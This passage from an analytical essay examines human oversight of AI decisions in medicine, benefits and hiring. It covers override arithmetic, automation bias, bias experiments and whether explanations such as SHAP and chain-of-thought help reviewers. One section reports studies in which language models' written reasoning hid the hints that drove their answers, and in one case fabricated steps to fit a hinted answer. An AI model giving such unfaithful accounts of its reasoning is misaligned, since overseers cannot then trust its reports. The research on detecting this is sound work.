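The remaining disagreement is about which claims the objection applies to. Smart and colleagues conclude that the justification for moral knowledge cannot be reliabilist. A reliabilist can answer by separating the claim that a patient has a 27% chance of infection from the claim that this chance is high enough to justify antibiotics. Tests of the model can support the first claim, but the physician and the patient have to argue for the second, as they would if the figure had come from a textbook.

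A model's reliability can justify belief in its output only if the output is a factual claim that somebody can check. For example, a hospital can eventually find out which patients had an infection. Parole decisions are harder to check, because knowing which prisoners the police arrested again is not the same as knowing who committed another crime, and is further still from knowing who deserved to be released. If a system labels a prisoner "unsuitable for release", no set of past cases contains the right answers, so nobody can measure how reliable the label is.

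## What a human in or on the loop adds

A physician may examine a patient and conclude that he has no infection, while the hospital's model classifies him as infected and nobody can explain why. Krishnan called the problem of what to believe in such a case the reconciliation problem. Hatherley describes it as uncertainty about how much people should change their confidence in their own judgement when they see an output whose reasoning they do not understand.

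A human reviewer who disagrees with an opaque model cannot question it as she could a colleague, whose reasons might show her something she had missed. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses an argument by Grote and Berens, who compare her situation to peer disagreement, in which two equally competent people reach opposite conclusions.

According to Buijsman, Krishnan answers that the physician does not need an interpretable model as long as she knows which features it used. For example, if she knows that the model had the blood results but not the patient's medication, she can tell what her own judgement adds. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because lists of features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

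A reliabilist can give a simpler answer, which is to follow the physician or the model, whichever has the better record. Whether that is good advice depends on how often each is right and whether they make mistakes about the same patients.

### How well a reviewer must choose her overrides

In an invented example, the model is right about 90% of patients and the physician about 80%. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and their errors are independent, so she is right about 80% of the patients whom the model gets wrong, just as she is about everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients:

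| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 180 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 |

The physician and the model agree about 740 of the 1,000 patients and are right about 720 of them (97%). They disagree about the other 260, and the model is right about 180 of those (69%). When they disagree and the physician knows nothing else, she should lean towards the model, but with much less confidence than its overall accuracy of 90% suggests.

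The model's advantage over the physician comes entirely from patients about whom they disagree. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinical algorithms in general can outperform physicians only by contradicting them, yet physicians do not know what to do with information that conflicts with their beliefs.

Now let the physician override some of the outputs she disagrees with. Overriding a wrong output corrects an error, and overriding a right one creates an error. If she overrides a share w of the 80 wrong outputs and a share r of the 180 right ones, the number of correct decisions is:

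900 + 80w − 180r

Her review improves on the model alone only if w is more than 2.25 times r. Suppose she overrides 60% of the wrong outputs. If she also overrides 20% of the right ones, 912 decisions are correct. If she overrides 30% of the right ones, 894 are correct, which is fewer than the model gets right alone. If she always follows her own opinion, 800 are correct.

A more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the model is right 98% of the time and the physician is still right 80% of the time, she would have to override wrong outputs more than 12.25 times as often as right ones to improve the results. A reviewer who improved one model's results could therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor while working in the same way.

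Independent errors are also a generous assumption, because an unusual case may mislead both the physician and the model. Suppose she is still right about 80% of all patients but about only half of those whom the model gets wrong. Her review is then worth less in every respect:

| | Independent errors | Physician right in half of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of disagreement | 26% | 20% |
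| Model right when they disagree | 69% | 75% |
| Ratio that overrides must exceed | 2.25 | 3 |
| Correct when they agree | 97% | 94% |
| Correct if she overrides perfectly | 98% | 95% |

She cannot decide what to believe about a particular patient from these averages alone. She might be right 95% of the time when she feels certain, while the model is right about 90% of the same patients. If their errors are independent, she will be right in about 68% of their disagreements, so she should usually trust herself. But she needs evidence that she is right that often when she feels certain, and few hospitals record how sure their physicians were.

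The generality problem also affects the rule of following whichever party is more reliable. Hatherley points out that doctors might outperform a model across the whole population but not among people with a particular disease. Hatherley adds that claims of a model's superiority have usually proved exaggerated or misleading when examined closely. A hospital that wants to apply the rule should therefore measure how reliable its physicians and the model each are on its own patients, which means having physicians judge some cases without the model.

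### Deferring, overruling or asking a colleague

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine three general policies for handling such disagreements. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to give no treatment and watch the patient closely.

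Grote and Berens consider deferring to the system a reasonable policy when it has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. But that is also a reason to expect it to share clinicians' mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues object that Dr. Parker has evidence the system lacks, since she can see that the patient is stable and she has heard about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners.

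Another policy is to let the human overrule the system. Many guidelines require this option, as does Article 14 of the AI Act, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when a person should use it. As a warning from outside medicine, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

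Kempt and Nagel propose asking a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the model. In the example with independent errors, a second physician who is also right 80% of the time would review 260 cases. She would side with the model on 144 of the 180 cases it got right, and with her colleague on 64 of the 80 it got wrong. Together with the 720 cases in which the first physician and the model were both right, that makes 928 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the model alone.

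The gain depends on the second physician judging for herself. If she favors her colleague so much that she sides with the model on only 90 of those 180 patients, the total drops to 874. Pozzi and colleagues add that waiting for a second opinion can harm a patient who needs prompt treatment, and that the second physician may disagree with both the model and the first physician.

They conclude that people need not always resolve a disagreement by deciding who has more authority. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system first proposed. Compromise is sensible for treatments, which often allow a middle course. The scan either shows a clot or it doesn't, but the physician can still treat the answer as uncertain. If she thinks there is a 69% chance that the model is right, she has good reason to order another test before doing anything risky.

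### Why the physician should judge first

These figures are for a physician who makes up her mind before she sees the output. If she sees it first, it can influence what she notices and how she interprets it. Suppose she then adopts the model's answer in half of the 260 cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, whether or not that answer is right. The two now agree about 870 patients, and 93% of their shared answers (810) are correct, down from 97%. If she always adopts the model's answer, they agree about every patient and are right 90% of the time, the same as the model alone.

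The hospital's records would show a physician's approval in all of these cases. A high rate of agreement with the model could mean that the model is excellent or that she has stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital needs to know what she thought before she saw the output.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that automation bias can lead clinicians, especially when short of time, to disregard contrary evidence and even reverse a correct decision. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output therefore does not guarantee a good final decision, although it does leave a record of an independent opinion.

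*Black-box assisted medical decisions* defends a practice in which a doctor makes an initial decision, consults the model and then independently confirms whatever it suggests. It compares the doctor to a writer using a spelling checker, who can see at once whether a suggested correction is right. A doctor can likewise confirm a fracture she overlooked once a model points it out, but she cannot confirm a prediction that a patient who seems well will develop sepsis tonight, because there may be nothing yet for her to find.

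### A person on the loop

A person on the loop often sees only a fraction of what a system does. For example, if a benefits agency uses a model to decide 1,000 claims a day, the model might get 100 of them wrong. An official who has time to check 50 claims chosen at random will see 5 of the errors on average, and the other 95 will go through unchecked.

Her checks may not improve the day's results. If she is right 80% of the time and replaces every output she disagrees with, she will correct 4 of the 5 errors but spoil 9 of the 45 correct decisions. The agency ends the day with 895 correct decisions instead of 900.

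So the official's presence doesn't give anyone a good reason to believe the 950 outputs she did not check. Any good reason must come from monitoring the process, and random checks help with that. Finding 5 errors in 50 claims suggests an error rate of 10%, but with so few claims the true rate could easily be between 3% and 22%. If she finds 100 errors in 1,000 checks over 20 days, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. If the rate then starts to rise, she can stop the system.

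This only works if the agency finds out the right answer for each sampled claim. If the official treats every disagreement as a model error, she will count about 13 errors in a typical batch of 50, including 9 cases where she is wrong and the model is right. She will then estimate the error rate at 26%, when it is really 10%. The sampled claims therefore need a slower, more thorough investigation than her usual check.

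The agency could instead send her the claims where the model's confidence is lowest. If the model is wrong on 40% of those, she will see 20 errors in 50 claims instead of 5. But these claims are not typical, so she cannot use them to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, and the agency also needs to have some claims checked at random.

Monitoring also comes too late for the 95 people whose claims the model wrongly decided that day. Many of these decisions can still be corrected if the people affected challenge them. An attack by an autonomous weapon cannot be undone, so a low error rate measured afterwards is a much poorer substitute for checking each attack beforehand.

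### Knowledge, time, authority and motive

Effective oversight requires a person who knows enough to spot errors and has the time to look for them, the authority to act on what she finds, and a reason to make the effort.

The most useful knowledge for an overseer is independent evidence about the case, such as what Dr. Parker learns by talking to her patient. An overseer also needs to know how often the system is wrong, but telling people this may not change their behaviour much. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which lay participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. They adjusted somewhat more after seeing how well the model performed.

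Training can even worsen results. Buijsman also describes a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, a language model from 2023. On a business problem for which the model lacked important context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those of unaided colleagues. The drop was 29% for those who had received brief training in using it and 16% for those who had not. The training taught consultants how to use the model, but not necessarily when to distrust it, and Buijsman suggests that the trained consultants copied its answers more readily.

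Whether reviewers have enough time depends on staffing. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking all 1,000 claims takes about 83 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for more than ten people. An agency that assigns two people has in effect chosen to have most claims checked superficially or not at all.

Formal authority to override a system is not much use if people suffer consequences for using it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that people have a disincentive to depart from. A judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom an algorithm rates as high-risk, and a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. Pozzi and colleagues note that Bjerring and Busch, who favour deferring to superior systems, put the burden of proof on the clinician who overrides one. A hospital that requires written reasons for overriding an output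 but not for following it makes following it easier, even when the output is wrong.

Opacity can add to this pressure. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that clinicians are liable for a black box's mistakes but cannot justify contradicting it, because it gives no reasoning for them to refute. Opponents reply that the output is only one part of a wider assessment, and that doctors rely on MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works. The reply is right when there is other evidence. A physician can justify overriding the model by writing that the blood test was normal and the patient looked well, without refuting anything inside the model. She cannot justify an override if the output is her only evidence.

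An overseer may have all of this and still not check. An official who finds an error in every tenth case is regularly reminded why checking matters. With a better model, she might find one in every hundred, and most of her checking would seem wasted. She may also have goals other than getting the right answer. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that, in interviews and workshops for a European Commission study of hiring and lending, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

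### People who ignore better advice

Some people do not use good advice even when they are paid to be right. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman summarises, participants earned extra money for each hotel review they correctly judged as deceptive or genuine. They gave their own answer, saw the output of a model that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. Among those who saw the output without an explanation, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. When participants disagreed with the model, they kept their original answer 72% of the time.

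This result cannot be explained only by people not following the model, although Buijsman reads it that way. Participants switched to the model's answer in 28% of disagreements. If the model was right about 86% of the reviews they saw, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, switching at random that often would have raised their accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Their accuracy fell slightly, so either they tended to switch when the model was wrong, or the model did worse on these reviews than its overall accuracy suggests. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions, but weaker evidence that this happens because people don't follow the model.

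Overconfidence may be part of the problem. Buijsman reports that in a study by He and colleagues (2023), varying the AI system's accuracy made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, and participants always did worse than the system. Researchers have linked this to people overestimating their own performance. Someone who wrongly believes she is right 95% of the time will override a model she knows is right 90% of the time.

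### People who follow worse advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had people make risky financial choices in a game and found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led them to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted their own assessment and other information they had (quoted in Buijsman).

Biased hiring advice is a particularly important test of human review, because employers often present that review as a safeguard. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

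In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had matched their résumés for quality. Two were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed who was not paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one racial group than the other.

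Participants first chose without advice. In three later rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The moderate bias was based on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. In the severe condition, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the system was moderately biased towards white candidates, almost exactly the rate at which it recommended them, and to 90% when that bias was severe. When the system was severely biased against white candidates, the figure fell to 9%. Participants resisted the severely biased recommendations a little and the moderately biased ones hardly at all. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

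Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers removed the rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, about 15% of them. A better explanation is that participants had no evidence against any single recommendation. The candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't lead to worse choices, and the bias showed only in the pattern across recommendations. An employer could detect it by comparing recommendation rates across hundreds of applicants, but a recruiter reviewing one shortlist might never notice it.

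Most participants were not professional recruiters, and few recruiters choose between such evenly matched candidates. Wilson and colleagues also found signs that taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%. However, none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the effect is unproven and needs further research.

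In a European Commission experiment, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with either fair or biased AI recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*). Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They were more likely to accept recommendations that matched their own discriminatory preferences, especially for candidates similar to themselves.

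These professionals often rejected the advice, but their overrides did not distinguish fair systems from biased ones. In the example of the physician and the model, a reviewer who overrode 45% of the right outputs and 45% of the wrong ones would reduce the number of correct decisions from 900 to 855. The comparison is rough, because a biased system can still give good advice about many individual candidates, but it shows why a high override rate does not prove that oversight is effective.

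### When a better model leads to worse decisions

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when a system is good. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a popular account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgements against actual scores.

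Buijsman reports that recruiters whose AI system was 85% accurate spent less time on the task, clicked less and did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a better system gives people less reason to stay attentive, so it replaces their effort instead of adding to it.

Lower effort may not be the only explanation. Experienced recruiters tended to think more independently. They did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% system but worse with the 85% system, and worse still with a system that was always right. This pattern would be expected if they rejected too much good advice. Whether this independence helps depends on how often the system is wrong, so an employer cannot choose good overseers by experience alone.

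A hospital that upgrades its model should test the physicians and the new model together, because their combined results may improve less than the model did, or not at all.

### Results across many studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

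The relevant comparison depends on the alternative. If a hospital would otherwise rely on unaided physicians, a combination that beats them is an improvement, even if the model alone would have done better still. If the hospital is considering automation and adds a physician as a safeguard, it needs to know whether she makes the results better or worse than the model's alone. In the earlier example, the physician's overrides bring the total to 870 correct decisions, which is 70 more than a physician working alone and 30 fewer than the model alone. A seller could advertise only the gain over the physician.

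Results also varied widely around the average. MIT Sloan reports that combining humans and AI led to losses on decision tasks, while results were much better on tasks that involved creating content, including those that used generative AI. Combinations also tended to do better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that someone who is better than a model at a task is also better at telling when its output is wrong. This pattern is a problem for the usual argument for human review, because hospitals and employers have the most reason to adopt a model when it outperforms their staff.

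The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so they are weak evidence about today's models. Better models leave fewer errors for people to correct, which makes the override ratio harder to reach, but they may also give people better evidence.

More recent reviews of clinical studies are more encouraging about AI assistance, though most address a different question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. But only 36 of the 67 comparative studies of diagnosis also measured the AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the clinician improved on it. Most studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

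Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where a clinician working with AI outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, is uncommon. The effects varied with the clinicians' expertise and how they worked with the AI. These findings are more consistent with the results of Vaccaro and colleagues than the count of 76 out of 87 might suggest.

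### Where review has helped

The clinical successes include AI assistance that helped junior radiologists find hip fractures on X-rays. AI support for detecting bleeding in the brain worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In both cases, the clinician can look again at the part of the image the system flags. Results were worse when systems raised frequent false alarms or fitted poorly into clinicians' work, because staff then had more to review and were interrupted more often.

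A study of real recruitment also found a benefit. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recommendation system gave the recruiter a list of candidates. The recruiter could consult or skip the list, and could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs that hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

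Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified men and women were selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who first looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. Some of the difference may therefore come from the jobs rather than from combining human and AI. The study also measured fairness between men and women, not whether recruiters found the best candidates, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

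Even so, the working conditions were very different from those in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Jobindex's Danish recruiters were responsible for the final list, viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job, and could add candidates the system had missed, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject its suggestions cannot do. Wilson's participants had five résumés and four minutes, and could not look for other candidates.

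## Whether explanations improve human decisions

An explanation could help a reviewer override more of an AI system's wrong outputs and fewer of its right ones, if it let her see whether an output was well supported. It could also make her more willing to agree with the system whether or not it is right. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to count overrides of right and wrong outputs separately, and compare reviewers who saw explanations with reviewers who saw the same outputs without them.

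### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. With a table of patient data, the result may be a list like COMPOSER's "top reasons". With an image, it is usually a heat map (also called a saliency map) that colours the areas that influenced the output most.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

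An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data. A physician might see the records of five earlier patients who resemble hers. How much she can learn from them depends on how the software picks them. If it picks the five closest matches and four of them had an infection, that is some evidence that her patient has one too. If it picks only cases whose outcome matches the model's prediction, they will seem to confirm the prediction even when it is wrong.

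Large language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences. In one common form, chain of thought, the model writes out a series of steps before its answer. The steps are easy to read but may not describe how the model reached the answer.

### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) is a widely used attribution method. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The credit for feature i is:

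φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The sum covers every S that leaves out i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins S. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when i is added, if the features join one at a time in a random order.

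Suppose a model uses two features. It puts a patient's risk of infection at 10% with neither feature, 30% with only A, 20% with only B and 60% with both. For a patient who has both, there are two possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| B first, then A | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

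A receives 30 points and B receives 20. Together they account for the 50 points between 10% and 60%.

From an explanation, a physician might learn that a high lactate reading raised a patient's score more than a fast pulse did. She can then ask whether the laboratory mixed up two samples, and she may know that the patient's pulse is fast because he has just climbed the stairs. She can also notice when a feature moves the score in a direction that makes no medical sense.

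The points do not show that the 60% is correct, because the formula uses only the model's outputs and not what happened to patients. If only 25% of patients with both features are infected, the model is badly wrong, but A still receives 30 points and B 20.

Feature attributions also don't show how the features combine. Another model might give 10% with neither feature, 40% with A, 30% with B and 60% with both. A always adds 30 points and B always adds 20, so the attribution is the same as for the first model. But without A, the high lactate, the patient's score would fall to 20% in the first model and only to 30% in the second. A counterfactual explanation would show this difference. Neither kind of explanation shows what treatment would do, since a drug that slows the heart might lower the score without curing an infection.

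In practice, SHAP usually starts from the model's average prediction instead of a patient with no features. Developers must choose values for the features left out of a set, and different choices can change the points. The software often estimates the sum because 20 features form more than a million sets. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) cites a study in which even people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning found SHAP explanations confusing and classified cases no better with them.

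### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to its reader. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients was faithful but implausible, and that combination exposed the error. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide an error. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

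An unfaithful explanation may still contain a good reason. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects an improvement to the organisation's technology, citing a lack of money. The organisation does lack the money, and that is a good reason to refuse, but the manager's actual worry is how the change would affect their own role. If a colleague finds the money, the manager will still refuse.

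A language model's explanation of its diagnosis may mention a shadow on a lung scan that played no part in the diagnosis. If the radiologist can see the shadow too, she can use it as evidence about the patient, but not to predict how the model will read the next scan or to rule out that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image.

Masking tests can check the faithfulness of both heat maps and written reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a version for language models that changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning. For example, if the reasoning bases a diagnosis on a shadow in a scan, but the diagnosis stays the same without the shadow, the shadow was probably not decisive.

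### Whether language models report their real reasons

Researchers often test a language model by including a hint towards one answer in the question. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, but their written reasoning never mentioned the order. In another case, a model was given the hint that the answer to a calculation was 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inserting an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the steps would lead to 4. Some models also make a mistake in their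 written steps and still give the right answer, so something other than those steps must have produced it.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 are old models, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more faithful, though far from perfect. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such models with six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of the cases where they used it. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rate may be out of date.

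When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the omission is not always a sign of unfaithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that the model may have run out of computing budget before completing the reasoning. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but a model can also go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Its steps on a hard calculation may therefore be more informative than its reasons for an answer it could give at once.

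Unfaithful reasoning does not reliably indicate a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. In one version of the open model Qwen3, wrong answers depended more on steps that lacked proper support than correct ones did. In other models the link was weaker and sometimes almost absent.

A language model's reasoning may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis, so a physician should treat that reasoning as an argument to check against the patient's scan and records.

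### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations. The effect of the explanation itself is the difference from people who saw only the prediction, which was 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points.

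The weaker studies reported larger gains. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The kinds of explanation in these studies may have a small average benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

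Feature attribution added 0.11 standard deviations and example-based explanations added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. The differences between these types were not significant, so the results do not show that attribution works best. The analysis left out studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, so it cannot show whether explanations help people learn over time.

Clinical studies often cannot separate an explanation's effect from the prediction's. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty, with both good and bad effects. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports that 20 physicians' accuracy in predicting whether lung cancer treatment would control the disease rose from 57% without help to 65% with a model's prediction and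 a SHAP explanation. No physician saw the prediction alone, so the study cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

### Following more advice without catching more errors

Explanations can raise accuracy without making people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw explanations in plain language. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

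Accuracy rose by about 2.9 points because most of the advice was correct. People followed 4.7% more of the correct advice, which made up three quarters of the total, and this added 3.5 points. They also overrode 2.3% less of the wrong advice, which took away 0.6 points. If only 25% of the advice had been correct, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants could not use the agreement to judge whether the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could contain the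 same errors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging main result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their trial, 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases with scans and a short description, and wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Some had no AI help, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

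However, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave a plain answer. The extra correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, even if they ignored the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. A regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

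Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. This is consistent with the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. But it does not fit the comparison with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning (30.4%) as without it (25.0% to 30.6%). Each format included only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

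*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which heat maps gave different results. In one, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had a lesion. All of them saw an AI score, and some also saw a heat map. The heat map raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lesions found and the share of healthy images correctly cleared) from 79.1% to 83.8%.

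Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy images without the heat map and about 10 with it. With the heat map, radiologists followed more of the correct outputs but overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 57.7% without it. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that drop.

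In the other experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of circuit boards. With heat maps, their balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they found 93% of the defects instead of 82%. They followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of the wrong ones.

| Task and explanation | Right outputs followed, without and with explanation | Wrong outputs overruled, without and with explanation |
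|---|---|---|
| Car prices, plain-language text | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Radiology cases, step-by-step reasoning | 81–90%, 91–94% | 69–75%, 70% |
| Chest X-rays, heat map | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |
| Circuit boards, heat map | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |

The ranges for the radiology cases depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. In all four comparisons, people followed more of the right outputs with an explanation, but only the factory workers clearly caught more of the wrong ones.

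### Explanations and trust

People may trust a system more because it offers explanations, whether or not the explanations help them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 200 people who judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000. They manipulated the data so that the AI system was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations, and this group rated the system as more transparent.

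Participants who found the system more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Overall, they more often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from the AI, but also from a wrong answer to a correct one.

The link between explanations and over-reliance is weaker than this suggests. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the system transparent. People inclined to trust the AI may have rated it as transparent for that reason. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only about 0.10 with both trust and switching to wrong answers. In a sample of 200, correlations that small can easily arise by chance. The experiment supports a possible route from explanations to over-reliance, but it doesn't show that explanations caused more mistakes.

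Trust in an explanation is a poor measure of whether it improves decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians diagnosed lung conditions with explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. They trusted highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Accuracy averaged over 95%, which left little room for improvement, and the study had no condition without an explanation.

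### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Two papers from 2021 argued against post hoc explanations in medicine. Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold" because they offer rationalisations that satisfy people's wish to understand a model without improving their understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues, who called explainable AI in health care a "false hope", argued that explaining how a model reached its output does not justify accepting it. Rudin, who prefers interpretable models, argued that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model and make it unnecessary.

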